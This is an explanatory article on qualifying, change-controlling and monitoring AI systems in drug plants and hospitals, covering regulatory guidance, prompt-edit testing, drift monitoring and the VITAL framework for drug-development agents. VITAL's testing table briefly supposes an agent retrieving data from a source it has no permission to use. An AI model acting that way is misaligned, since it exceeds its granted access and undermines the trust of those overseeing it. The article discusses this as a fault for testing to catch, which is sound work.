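When a firm moves an AI tool to a new site, the evidence supporting its use can stop applying even if every file and setting stays the same. This happened with a deviation-rating tool that Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. The tool had learned from data at a sterile plant, and it rated every event at a packaging site medium or low.

Besides rating events, the tool asked the person reporting an incident a few questions and proposed text for the corrective and preventive action, the firm's plan to fix the problem and stop it from happening again. The quality team approved the ratings one by one, and Bhandari's team found the fault only in a periodic review, when it saw that one site never had a high-risk event.

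The firm has since tightened its change control to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that the training data did not cover.

The mechanism is plausible, but Bhandari gives no counts, so it is unclear how many serious events the firm underrated or whether this affected any products. The account also comes from a consultant who advises firms on compliance.

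A pattern like this takes time to appear. Suppose one in ten deviations at the packaging site deserved a high rating. A run of 29 ratings without a "high" would then happen by luck less than 5 percent of the time (0.9^29). A site with ten deviations a month would take about three months to reach 29, and a site with two a month would take more than a year. Even then, the pattern would only be a reason to reread the reports, because a packaging site may really have fewer serious events than a sterile plant.

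Medical imaging models often lose accuracy on data from outside the setting they were trained in. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six studies that tested models both on data like their training data and on outside data. All six models did worse on the outside data, but the size of the drop varied widely. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3 to 91.1 percent at other hospitals. Another model, trained on a standard dataset, still found about the same share of true cases in a group of older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent. This means false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every hundred patients without the condition. Doctors would probably notice that many false alarms, but they would be much less likely to notice if the model had started missing cases.

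Some models do worse in a new setting because they learned patterns specific to the old one. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes pneumonia models that relied on marks left by a particular brand of X-ray machine, or on one site's way of working. It also gives the hypothetical example of a hospital warning system that learns from how often staff order laboratory tests. If doctors at one hospital order a certain test only for patients who worry them, the order itself predicts trouble, but it has no predictive value at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

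Buyers often cannot find out in advance how well a model will work at a new site. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 (5.5 percent) of the records it analysed in detail. It also mentions a widely used commercial sepsis prediction model that performed worse when researchers tested it at new institutions. A hospital group that opens a new clinic should therefore treat the clinic as a new installation, even if the clinic uses the same software, account and prompt.

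### New tasks and growing reliance

A steriliser is difficult to use for a completely different purpose, but the summariser runs on a general-purpose model. If the screen accepts free text, a nurse can ask it which of two patients should go first. The model will probably give a fluent answer, although the hospital approved it only for summarising records and set no pass mark for ranking patients.

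Doctors disagree about whether such uses are acceptable. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, some respondents thought that limiting AI to its designed purpose would stifle innovation. One compared new uses with prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted staff to keep to the designed purpose because it is the use most likely to have been evaluated. The comparison with drugs only partly holds, because a nurse who asks the summariser to rank patients has no error rate to look up, while a doctor who prescribes a drug for a new purpose knows that it contains the same substance at the same dose and can often look up its side effects.

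Nobody appears to have measured how often staff put approved AI tools to new uses. The closest figures are indirect and come from an American Medical Association survey, reported in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. The average number of AI uses per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. Some of the new uses may involve tools that an employer approved for something else, but others will involve separate tools with their own approval. A hospital could get a better figure by reading a random sample of the summariser's logged requests each month and counting those that aren't for summaries.

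Users can come to rely on a tool more without anyone deciding that they should. During PQ, nurses know that the tool is new and probably check the record often. After six months of mostly correct summaries, they may check it only when something looks odd. The model performs as it did in the trial, but more of its omissions reach patients. In the earlier example, nurses who caught only three omissions in ten did worse than nurses with no summariser.

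The hospital can look for this in its logs. If nurses opened the full record for 90 percent of patients in the first month and 40 percent in the sixth, the PQ result no longer describes how they work. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the summaries may have improved or nurses may have stopped reading the record. The hospital could find out which by planting errors in a simulated shift and checking whether nurses catch them.

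### The case against locking everything

Many changes are harmless and some make the system safer, which is an argument against dealing with these problems by locking the prompt, the documents and every setting on the day of approval. Afrasyab's cautious prompt cut potentially harmful treatment recommendations from 13.2 to 3.3 percent. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, reports that a short expert persona raised the accuracy of seven leading models from 83.6 to 90.0 percent on a question about antibiotics before dental work. In another study it covers, refining the prompt raised the share of brain metastases that a system detected from 84 to 98 percent.

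Refusing a change can also be dangerous. If the hospital adopts a new sepsis protocol but nobody is allowed to update the document store, the summariser will keep retrieving the old one.

The evidence supports this objection, but not letting staff make changes untested. Researchers knew that these edits helped because they measured the results. Nobody could have told from the wording alone, since Commey's general rules looked sensible too. An edit can also improve the average without anyone knowing what it does to the most serious cases. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, asked ten ChatGPT models how urgently 45 real patients needed care. A prompt based on how experienced people make decisions raised accuracy from 63.3 to 67.6 percent, mostly because the models recognised more of the patients who could safely stay at home (29.8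 percent, up from 13.4 percent).

With such a prompt, the model could also send home someone who needs an ambulance. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. Kopka and Feufel ran each case ten times on each model, but repeating the same two emergencies does not show how the model would handle others. The average improvement is real, but an emergency department would need to test the prompt on many more emergencies before adopting it.

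Another argument is that strict locks drive staff to unapproved tools. Unapproved use is common. Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned a survey of more than 500 health workers, in which 40 percent had encountered unauthorised AI tools at work and about 17 percent had used one. Among the care providers who had used one, 45 percent gave a faster workflow as the main reason and 24 percent gave better functionality. The company sells clinical software, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved tools, but the reasons are believable.

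There is also a lot of unmet demand. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* surveyed 941 academic physicians. Of these, 795 either could not use AI at work or did not know whether they were allowed to, and 651 of those 795 said they would use it if their workplace permitted it.

None of this shows that locks cause the problem, which would take a comparison of hospitals that lock their approved tools with similar hospitals that don't. In Black Book Market Research's *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI"*, 78 percent of 208 radiologists reported unapproved AI use at their organisations, but fewer than one in five said their organisation strongly enforced a policy on public language models. Staff may therefore use unapproved tools because nobody stops them, rather than because the approved ones are too rigid, but a flash poll by a market research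 firm is weak evidence for either explanation.

The hospital can reduce the risk without settling that question. Operators can adjust a steriliser within a tested range, and nurses could have similar freedom. The hospital could let them choose a short or long summary, sorted by date or by problem, after testing all four combinations. It could lock the rest of the prompt but give staff a separate copy to try out on old records. When someone finds a better wording, the hospital could test it on a fixed set of cases before adopting it. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. A set that size would reveal a drop like the one from 26 passes to 9, but not a slight increase in a rare omission.

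That test has to be quick as well as sound. If a one-line change takes six weeks to approve, a nurse can paste a patient's record into a public chatbot in the meantime, and the hospital will not know which model wrote the summary.

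## Change control, monitoring and retesting after release

Drug plants send every change through the same procedure, whether it is a new type of gasket or a new production line, but the amount of work depends on the risk. In principle, a hospital could handle a one-line prompt edit the same way, quickly enough that nobody is tempted to bypass the procedure.

### One change from request to effectiveness check

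Suppose the plant wants to buy some of its vials from a second glass supplier. Nobody will touch the vial inspector's model, cameras or software, so the IT department may not see this as a change to the AI system at all. Clause 10.1 of PIC/S's draft Annex 22 covers it anyway, because it includes changes to the physical objects that the model uses as input. The change might go like this:

1. The purchasing department describes the change. The new vials are slightly greener and have a rounder shoulder, and deliveries would start in March.
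2. The process expert and quality staff assess the risk. Greener glass might hide fibres, and a rounder shoulder might reflect light over a crack. They also check whether the change affects the product's licence, the written procedures or operator training.
3. They choose tests to match these risks. The model file is the same, so a replay check would add little. They need vials of the new glass with known cracks and fibres, plus several thousand good ones to count false rejects.
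4. Production, engineering and the quality unit approve the plan, including the pass marks.
5. Staff run the tests. If the model passes, they add the new glass to the intended use and start using it on the line. The quality unit approves the completed work.
6. After six months, staff check whether the change worked as planned, using limits they set in step 3, such as a false-reject rate below 1.2 percent.

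PIC/S describes separate approvals for going ahead with a change, for the completed work and, where needed, for the effectiveness check. The quality unit takes part in all of them. Each action has a deadline, and repeated extensions may indicate that the firm lacks control or staff. A firm that skips the effectiveness check must record why.

In PIC/S's example of an effectiveness check, a firm receives a complaint about a missing leaflet, strengthens its checks, and then reviews six months of process data and new complaints. Complaints are a reasonable measure there because anyone who opens the box can see that the leaflet is missing. They would be a poor measure for the new glass, since a hairline crack may let bacteria in without anyone noticing it. The plant should therefore also re-examine a sample of accepted vials.

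The same steps could take an afternoon for a prompt edit. A nurse proposes the wording, a pharmacist considers what the model might leave out as a result, the software runs the old and new prompts on stored test cases, and a second person approves the result. PIC/S requires approval "at an appropriate level in the organisation" and gives a board of specialists as an option for complex changes. Two named people may be enough to approve a new heading, but a connection to the pharmacy database probably needs the board.

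### Equivalent parts and accumulated changes

PIC/S lets firms skip full change control for a like-for-like replacement if they document and justify why the new part is equivalent. For a gasket, the part number and material may be enough. For an AI system, staff need to know which differences affect the output. Given Suzuki's results with different GPUs, a plant could treat a GPU of the same model as like for like after a short replay check, but not a newer GPU that the supplier calls compatible. A camera of the same model with new firmware would also need closer checking.

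PIC/S also has firms review their equipment at set intervals to catch minor changes that add up to a major one. The review can cover all changes, maintenance records and related deviations, and the firm decides how often to do it based on risk.

A firm can miss this kind of drift if it compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose the plant accepts any update that lowers crack detection by no more than one percentage point from the previous version's level. Four updates that each lower it by 0.8 points would all pass, and detection would fall from 95 to 91.8 percent. The plant should also compare each new version with the one it originally qualified. For a prompt, this means keeping the original text and rerunning it at each periodic review for as long as the supplier offers the model it was written for.

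### What the draft Annex 22 requires during use

Under clause 10.1, the firm puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before deployment. It documents every change to any of them and evaluates whether the model needs retesting. If it decides against a retest, it has to justify the decision fully. This requirement suits trained models because their behaviour can change in ways that nobody predicted.

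Clause 10.2 puts the model under configuration control and requires effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. At every start, the vial inspector's software could calculate the fingerprint of the model file and settings, compare it with the approved fingerprint, and shut down if the two differ. This would detect a supervisor's overnight change to the threshold. The hospital can do the same for its own prompt and documents, but for the supplier's hosted model it can only repeat the replay check.

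A fingerprint can't detect a dimmed lamp or a slipped camera, so Clause 10.3 requires regular monitoring of the model's performance metrics to detect changes in the system. The draft gives the example of lighting that deteriorates or changes. Clause 10.4 also requires monitoring inputs for drift. Neither clause specifies how often to monitor or how large a change should trigger action.

### Monitoring when the right answers arrive late or never

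Clause 10.3 is harder to meet than it looks, because the plant can calculate sensitivity only if it knows which vials were defective. Staff can examine the ejected vials the same day, but they may learn that an accepted vial was defective only from a complaint months later, or never.

Monitoring the ejection rate instead would reveal some failures but miss others. In an eight-hour day, the line inspects 144,000 vials, of which about 720 are defective. At 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, it ejects about 2,081. If sensitivity fell to 60 percent, it would eject about 216 fewer, and the drop would stand out against ordinary daily variation. But if specificity also fell to 98.85 percent, the line would eject about 215 more good vials. The total would hardly change, even though about 216 more defective vials a day would go out to patients.

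Sending vials with known defects through the line every morning avoids this problem, because staff know the correct result for each vial. Fifty such vials would quickly reveal a failed lamp or a camera out of focus. But because staff use the same fifty vials each day, the test shows only whether the line has changed, not how the model handles a type of crack missing from the set.

Input monitoring does not require knowing the right answers. The plant can track the average brightness and colour of the pictures, and the hospital can track the length of records, the number of blank fields and the share of patients with no medication list. A shift in these figures is a reason to investigate, though the model may still perform well. The model can also get worse without such a shift. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft from the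 forum through which national device regulators align their approaches, includes changes in clinical behaviour and patient management among the causes of drift. If the hospital starts giving a new drug that makes an old allergy dangerous, the records may look the same while the summaries become less safe.

Staff behaviour can also signal a problem. IMDRF suggests that the manufacturer investigate if clinicians often override a device even though its technical measures look normal. A low override rate is little proof that the device is working well, since staff may have stopped checking its output. For devices based on language models, IMDRF also suggests keeping logs of prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, to find unapproved uses.

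A device whose output varies between runs needs alarm limits that allow for that variation. IMDRF advises manufacturers to separate expected variation from a real decline. If the unchanged summariser omits between one and four facts each time it runs on the same test records, four omissions in a later run are no reason for alarm, but nine probably are. The hospital has to measure this normal range before release.

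To find omissions in live summaries, someone has to compare a random sample with the full records. If the omission rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the hospital would need to audit about 500 summaries to have better than an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation. At 100 audits a month, that takes five months. This monitoring can catch a lasting decline in quality, but it is too slow to protect patients who come in during the first weeks.

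### Ranges approved in advance

Under ICH Q8, an international guideline on drug development, a drug maker can map the combinations of materials and process settings that reliably give a good product. If the regulator approves this set of combinations, called the design space, the firm can make adjustments within it without treating them as changes. An adjustment that goes outside the design space counts as a change and normally starts a regulatory procedure. The European Commission's Annex 15 requires the process knowledge behind the design space to be available.

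An example in PI 006-4 illustrates this sort of mapping, although PIC/S uses it for packaging and not for a design space. A firm seals tablets into blister packs and tests the seals by putting the packs in dye under pressure and vacuum. At low sealing temperature and pressure, every pack leaks. As both increase, some packs pass, then all of them do, and eventually some begin to fail again. The firm repeats the test at different machine speeds and sets the machine in the middle of the region where every pack passes.

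US device law has a different kind of advance approval. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device, then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Congress added the legal basis, section 515C, in December 2022, according to FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft that covers devices in general. The current version for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and their likely impact.

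The methods are the most important part. They cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures in the earlier text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A manufacturer that wants to retrain a skin-lesion model each year would commit in advance to how it will collect the pictures, what the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new submission, even when the manufacturer has a plan.

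When a firm raises its sealing temperature within a mapped region, it already knows the results at the new setting. A retrained model, by contrast, did not exist when the FDA approved the plan, so the FDA approved only the test that the model would have to pass. Approving a test in advance suits AI better, but it depends much more on whether the test is good enough to catch a bad update.

So far, few manufacturers seem to use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at AI devices between 2023 and 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not have one. Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity". Timing may be part of the reason, since the FDA issued its first final guidance on AI plans only in December 2024.

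IMDRF's draft applies the idea to individual hospitals. It describes customisation, in which a site picks its settings from a range the manufacturer has already validated, and localisation, in which someone retrains the model on the site's data. Where national law allows predetermined plans, a regulator could approve both in advance. IMDRF also wants each site's version to be traceable, so that the manufacturer can find the cause of a failure and go back to an earlier version. IMDRF presents the draft as neither regulation nor guidance.

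### Could a hospital set a range for prompt edits?

A prompt has no equivalent of the sealing machine's safe region. Temperatures come in order, so an engineer who has tested 150 and 170 °C has some reason to expect 160 °C to work. Instructions in a prompt have no such order, and testing "list all current drugs" and "be brief" separately does not show what the model will do when it receives them together.

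The hospital can still approve a list of prompts. Short or long summaries, sorted by date or by problem, are a small range of tested options like the ones IMDRF describes. The list has to stay short, because ten optional sentences that staff can switch on and off give 1,024 different prompts, and testing each on 299 records would take 306,176 summaries. The hospital would also have to repeat the tests when the supplier replaces the model, because the list is valid only for the model staff tested it on.

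For new wording, the hospital could copy the structure of the FDA's plans and approve a procedure in advance. Its plan might allow edits to layout and terminology but exclude any instruction about urgency, certainty or what to leave out. Each permitted edit would have to pass a fixed test, and the old prompt would return automatically if omissions rose afterwards.

The main weakness is in sorting the edits. "Keep it to five lines" looks like a layout instruction, but it could remove an allergy listed on the sixth line. Staff therefore shouldn't be able to exempt an edit from testing by calling it cosmetic. The test also has to contain the right cases. Two hundred ordinary records without an omission would show only that the omission rate is below about 1.5 percent. If few of those patients take blood thinners, the result provides almost no evidence about omissions of blood thinners. The hospital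 could reserve a set of records from patients who all take them.

With these limits, a procedure for small edits seems workable, and better than either allowing unrestricted edits or sending each one through a six-week committee review. It would be less safe than the sealing machine's design space because it relies on a sample of cases rather than a mapped physical response.

### The cost of repeating the tests

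During PQ, the plant needed to test 299 defective vials and miss none to show 99 percent reliability. Getting the same evidence for each of six subgroups would require 1,794 vials, and repeating the test every month for all six subgroups would require 21,528 labelled vials a year.

For the vial inspector, checking the labels would take two experts about 120 hours a year if each spent ten seconds on every vial. Collecting thousands of new vials with realistic defects is much harder, especially for the rare defect types.

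Testing the summariser would take far more staff time. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to compare a summary with the full record, 21,528 cases take almost 3,600 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time pharmacists. Some of the tests also could not be done monthly. In a department with 200 patients a day, a group that makes up 1 percent of patients supplies about 60 cases a month, so collecting 299 takes five months.

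Requiring zero misses every month also creates false alarms. A model that is 99.9 percent reliable, ten times better than the requirement, would get through all 1,794 cases without a miss in only about one month in six. In the other months, the plant would have to investigate a model that was working well. After repeated false alarms, staff will probably start to take alarms less seriously.

PQ has already shown how well the system works, so later tests can concentrate on whether it has changed. The plant could pool the six groups and investigate only if the model misses six or more vials in a month. This would avoid many investigations, since the good model would cause a false alarm only about once in eight years. But pooling would make a problem with one kind of crack much harder to detect. If reliability fell to 99 percent in one group and stayed the same in the others, the pooled test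 would catch it in only about three months out of ten.

Other ways to reduce the work have their own costs:

| Retest plan for six subgroups | Labelled cases a year | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 299 per subgroup, monthly | 21,528 | Nothing by comparison |
| 299 per subgroup, every three months | 7,176 | A fault may last three months before the next test |
| 299 per subgroup, after each of three major changes | 5,382 | Drift that no recorded change caused |
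| 59 per subgroup, monthly | 4,248 | Each test shows 95 percent reliability, not 99 |
| One subgroup a month, 299 cases | 3,588 | Each subgroup waits six months for its turn |

PIC/S already accepts such reductions for manufacturing processes. After validation, a firm may keep sampling a high-risk product at the validation level until it has enough confidence, then reduce sampling gradually based on statistical analysis. For purified water, PIC/S describes a typical schedule that starts with one to four weeks of intensive testing at every outlet, followed by four to twelve weeks with fewer tests, then extended testing for up to a year to cover the seasons. The hospital could likewise audit many summaries in the first month after a change and fewer later. It should return to the higher rate after the next major change, because confidence in the old version doesn't fully carry over to the new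 one.

When only the software changes, the plant can reduce labeling work by running the old and new versions on the same stored pictures. If the versions disagree on 80 of 10,000 pictures, experts need to examine only those 80 to learn which version is better. This won't reveal defects that both versions miss, and it doesn't help with new glass.

Retesting only the functions that a change seems to affect is riskier for a fine-tuned model than for equipment. An engineer who replaces a steriliser's door seal can explain why the temperature sensors still work. Nobody can explain in the same way why fine-tuning would leave a model's other functions unaffected, so the model probably needs all the tests repeated.

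### Who answers for a user's change

A drug manufacturer remains responsible even if a contractor did the qualification work. The EU AI Act probably adds little for the vial inspector, because it doesn't list drug production as a high-risk use or include the laws on medicines among the product laws it refers to.

The Act matters more for the hospital because it lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Most duties for such systems fall on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The user has lighter duties, including following the instructions and monitoring how the system works. But under Article 25, a user becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes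 high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to ask for documented options. For example, switching between short and long summaries isn't a substantial modification if the provider's assessment covered both. But a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own initiative may well have made one if the model gets worse at detecting allergies.

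A new task can have the same effect without any technical work. Suppose a supplier sells the summariser only for shortening records, and it isn't classed as high-risk. If the hospital then adds an instruction to rank waiting patients by urgency, it has arguably turned the product into a triage system and become its provider. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds its own application around a general-purpose model, as in this example, may be the provider of that application from the start.

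These rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date will mostly come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a late modification can give the hospital new duties. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that EU guidance on how the Act fits with the device rules covers predetermined changes, but that guidance dates from before the postponement.

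Under existing EU device law, someone who changes a marketed device's purpose, or modifies it so that its compliance may be affected, generally takes on the manufacturer's obligations. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes an exception for health institutions, which may make either kind of change for use on multiple patients under certain conditions. These include keeping the device within the institution and showing that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. A hospital would have trouble showing this if its only reason for the change was that it preferred its own wording.

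In the United States, the device's manufacturer must get the FDA's permission for significant changes. A predetermined plan covers the changes the manufacturer described in it, but gives a hospital no general right to make its own. The FDA treats anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with many of the original manufacturer's duties. A hospital that fine-tunes a cleared device could fall under this definition. However, US law generally keeps the FDA out of a doctor's decision to use an unaltered device for an unapproved purpose in an individual patient.

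The law also excludes some software from the definition of a device, including certain tools that support clinicians who can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The summariser might be excluded, depending on how it works. The FDA would then have no authority over the hospital's edits, and a patient harmed by an edit would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

IMDRF notes that a manufacturer may depend on the hospital to collect monitoring data, even where the manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring. A manufacturer that never sees the hospital's prompt can't tell whether a rise in omissions came from its model or from a nurse manager's edit to the prompt. The contract should therefore list the settings the hospital may change, require each side to report its changes to the other, and specify who pays for retesting after each kind of change.

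## Why software regulators no longer insist on the four stages

The most serious objection to using design, installation, operational and performance qualification (DQ, IQ, OQ and PQ) for AI comes from within quality engineering. Regulators and standards bodies have worked with these four stages for decades, yet they let firms organise the work in other ways, especially for software. A hospital can reasonably ask why it should adopt the stages for a language model when regulators don't insist on them for a production database.

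### The FDA's view of software in 2002

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) gives IQ, OQ and PQ only two paragraphs. The agency wrote that the terms had served their purpose well and were "one of many legitimate ways" to organise checks at the user's site. But it thought many software professionals might not understand them, and did not use them elsewhere in the document.

The way software fails is a better reason to doubt the four stages than their vocabulary is. A steriliser can have a poor design, a badly welded pipe or a worn seal, but according to the FDA, most software faults come from design and development, because programs are easy to copy and do not wear out. A fault can stay hidden for a long time if the program rarely runs the code that contains it, then cause a failure without warning. Software is also quick to change, and a change that looks trivial can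 cause a serious fault elsewhere. The FDA concluded that testing alone is usually not enough, and that software development needs even tighter control than hardware development.

The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242, or 79 percent, the defect came from a change made to the software after the manufacturer had started distributing it. Testing the original version could not have found these defects, however carefully a firm had carried out IQ, OQ and PQ.

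AI models fit most of this description, but they are harder to copy reliably. Suzuki found that the same model can give different results on a different type of GPU, so checking the installed copy is more useful for an AI model than the FDA's account of ordinary software suggests.

The FDA also kept the main checks of IQ, OQ and PQ under other names. For testing at the user's site, it asked for a written plan, a record of formal acceptance, and evidence that staff had installed and configured the specified versions. The tests were to cover the full range of operating conditions and run long enough for the system to encounter a wide variety of events. Testers were also to check whether operators could use the system correctly and respond to its alarms in time.

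### Starting from risk

Manufacturers told the FDA that they wanted a more flexible way to validate software that changes often. The agency's current response is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced both the September 2025 version and the 2002 guidance's section on production and quality-system software.

Its scope is narrow. It covers software that makers of medical devices use in production or in their quality systems, including AI tools, but not software that is itself a medical device. The deep-learning system that inspects high-risk devices, described by Zanon Diaz and colleagues, would fall within it. The vial inspector works in a drug plant and the triage summariser in a hospital, so their owners could only borrow the method, which has four steps:

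1. The manufacturer lists what it will use each function of the software for. In one of the FDA's examples, staff type the time and temperature of a curing process into a spreadsheet. Assessing the supplier, then installing and configuring the program, may be enough. If staff add a formula that calculates whether the process is working properly, they may have to validate the formula too.
2. It rates the risk of each function by considering failures that are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely, such as a power cut. The risk is high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.
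3. It chooses tests to match the risk. High-risk functions usually get scripted tests, with written steps and expected results. For other functions, testers may explore the software freely or try to break it, for example by attempting to delete the audit trail. The manufacturer can do less testing if the supplier has already done some, or if a later inspection would catch the fault.
4. It records the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. The FDA prefers the software's own logs to screenshots and paper copies.

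Different functions of the same software can therefore need very different levels of testing. One FDA example is a system for managing faulty products. Opening a new case is not a high-risk function, because staff already separate and label the faulty items, so testers only do exploratory testing. Another function is used to decide whether the manufacturer needs to recall or correct products already shipped. If that failed, dangerous products could stay in use, so the manufacturer writes a detailed protocol, repeats the tests in various scenarios, and has an authorised person sign the results.

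The method doesn't necessarily mean less testing for AI. The FDA's examples of high risk include software that inspects products with little or no human review, so a model that accepts or rejects pacemakers by itself would need rigorous testing.

### ASTM E2500 and physical equipment

Engineers have loosened the four stages for physical equipment too. ASTM International, a standards organisation, issued its guide E2500 in 2007 and a major revision, E2500-25, in March 2025. *ASTM E2500-25 Standard Guide* (Wisniewski, 2026) describes work organised as specification, design and verification, followed by acceptance and release.

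The team starts with the product qualities that matter to patients, then identifies the process conditions that control those qualities and the parts of the machine that control those conditions. For the steriliser, the team would start with sterility, move to the temperature and time in the coldest part of the chamber, and then to the temperature sensors, steam valve and controller. It concentrates verification on these parts. The machine's energy use matters to the plant, but ordinary engineering checks can cover it.

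The quality unit also has a different role. It approves the overall plan, the design qualification and the final statement that the machine is fit for use, but it does not have to approve each commissioning test in advance. Technical experts choose the tests and acceptance criteria. The process is not strictly sequential, so the team can return to the requirements after a risk assessment. Wisniewski adds that later changes may need only engineering change management, not the full GMP procedure, if they don't affect critical features.

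That last rule would be hard to apply inside an AI model, because nobody can separate the critical parameters, which detect cracks, from the harmless ones.

In 2011 the FDA made a related change for manufacturing processes, replacing its 1987 guideline with a three-stage scheme that runs from process design through commercial production. PharmTech's 2009 position paper *Are We Abandoning IQ and OQ*, prompted by a draft of that guidance and the first version of E2500, warned of an effort to eliminate both stages.

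ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Specification, Design, and Verification of Pharmaceutical and Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), known as E2500, has not entirely dropped the four stages. The 2025 revision added DQ as a defined term, and it describes its approach as a way to satisfy requirements for design, installation, operation and performance. It refers readers to the GAMP guides for software qualification, so a plant could use it for the vial inspector's conveyor but would need other guidance for the model.

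In PI 006-4, PIC/S reproduces ASTM's diagram of the process and accepts the approach where appropriate. It also describes the traditional stages as long established and proven in practice, and organises its own advice around them. The EU's Annex 15 will probably keep them too. GMP-Publishing's *EMA Revision of Annex 15 Delayed* reports that the first draft of the revised annex is now due in December 2026 and the final text in April 2028. The revision is meant to extend the annex's binding force and align it with newer guidance on risk management.

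### VITAL: testing how an agent reached its answer

None of the four worked examples in the FDA's 2026 guidance is an AI system. VITAL, a framework that Burugupalli and colleagues published in 2026, is for drug-development AI agents, which plan a series of steps and use tools to carry them out. Its four layers are defining the use and its risk, setting up controls, testing behaviour, and documenting the evidence.

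The main difference from ordinary software testing is in the third layer. Testers examine the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer itself, in five areas:

| Area | Example of a fault that a plausible answer could hide |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | The agent blames trial sites for slow enrolment when strict entry criteria are the cause |
| Use of tools | It runs the right calculation with the wrong setting |
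| Retrieval | It takes data from a source it has no permission to use |
| Coordination between agents | One agent omits information that the next one needs |
| Interaction with people | The reviewer sees the final recommendation but not the earlier mistake |

VITAL is based on 113 documents, interviews with 18 experts, and a comparison of existing rules and standards, including the FDA's 2026 guidance and the draft Annex 22. In that comparison, the existing rules and standards covered intended use, risk, data and change control well, but set no minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling its tools, reconstructing its steps, or securing the transfer of information between agents. VITAL's developers chose the categories, and the gaps are the ones VITAL is meant to fill, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

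To decide how much testing a use needs, Burugupalli and colleagues calculate a risk score:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

A measures autonomy, from 1 for a system that only retrieves information to 10 for one that keeps changing its own decision rules. Two multipliers can each raise the score by up to 50 percent, one if mistakes are hard to undo and the other if people cannot see how the system reached its answer. The score also rises if patients could be affected, and it triples if the system is directly involved in their care.

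The paper applies the framework to four uses, two of them based on systems that AstraZeneca had built. A tool that recommends trial sites scored 6.9, which is moderate risk, and one that weighs up trial designs scored 30.4, which is very high. With a set of smaller multipliers, three of the four uses dropped by one risk category. The paper calls the multipliers illustrative and lets each organisation set its own, so a company that wants to do less testing could choose multipliers that justify it.

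Nobody has yet shown that VITAL catches more faults than existing methods. The VITAL paper acknowledges this and outlines a plan to evaluate the framework for 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. Possible measures include whether independent assessors assign the same risk category, how long a decision takes, and what share of a list of known failure types the tests detect. The paper also suggests changing a system in ways that should or should not affect its risk, without telling the assessors which is which. That would be a good test, but both companies employ some of the people who wrote the framework, so an outside trial would still be useful.

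### Whether only the paperwork has changed

Supporters of the four stages can reply that the alternatives still ask the same questions and drop only the fixed set of protocols and reports. The comparison largely bears this out:

| Question | Four stages | FDA's software guidance | ASTM E2500-25 | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the design suit the use? | DQ | Intended use, supplier assessment | Specification, design review and DQ | Intended use and risk |
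| Is the right version in place? | IQ | Check of versions and settings | Verification of installation | Record of versions, tools and permissions |
| Does it work across its range? | OQ | Tests over the operating range | Verification of operation | Scenario tests of the agent's steps |
| Does it work in normal use? | PQ | Extended testing at the user's site | Verification of performance | Tests of human oversight, monitoring |

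The FDA's 2026 method relaxes testing as well as paperwork for lower-risk functions. Some kinds of unscripted testing need no test plan, so manufacturers don't have to set a pass mark in advance. In one of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer does not test a program's reporting functions because the supplier has validated them and nobody will use the reports for quality decisions. By contrast, in 1987 the agency told manufacturers that a supplier's assurances about its equipment were usually not enough.

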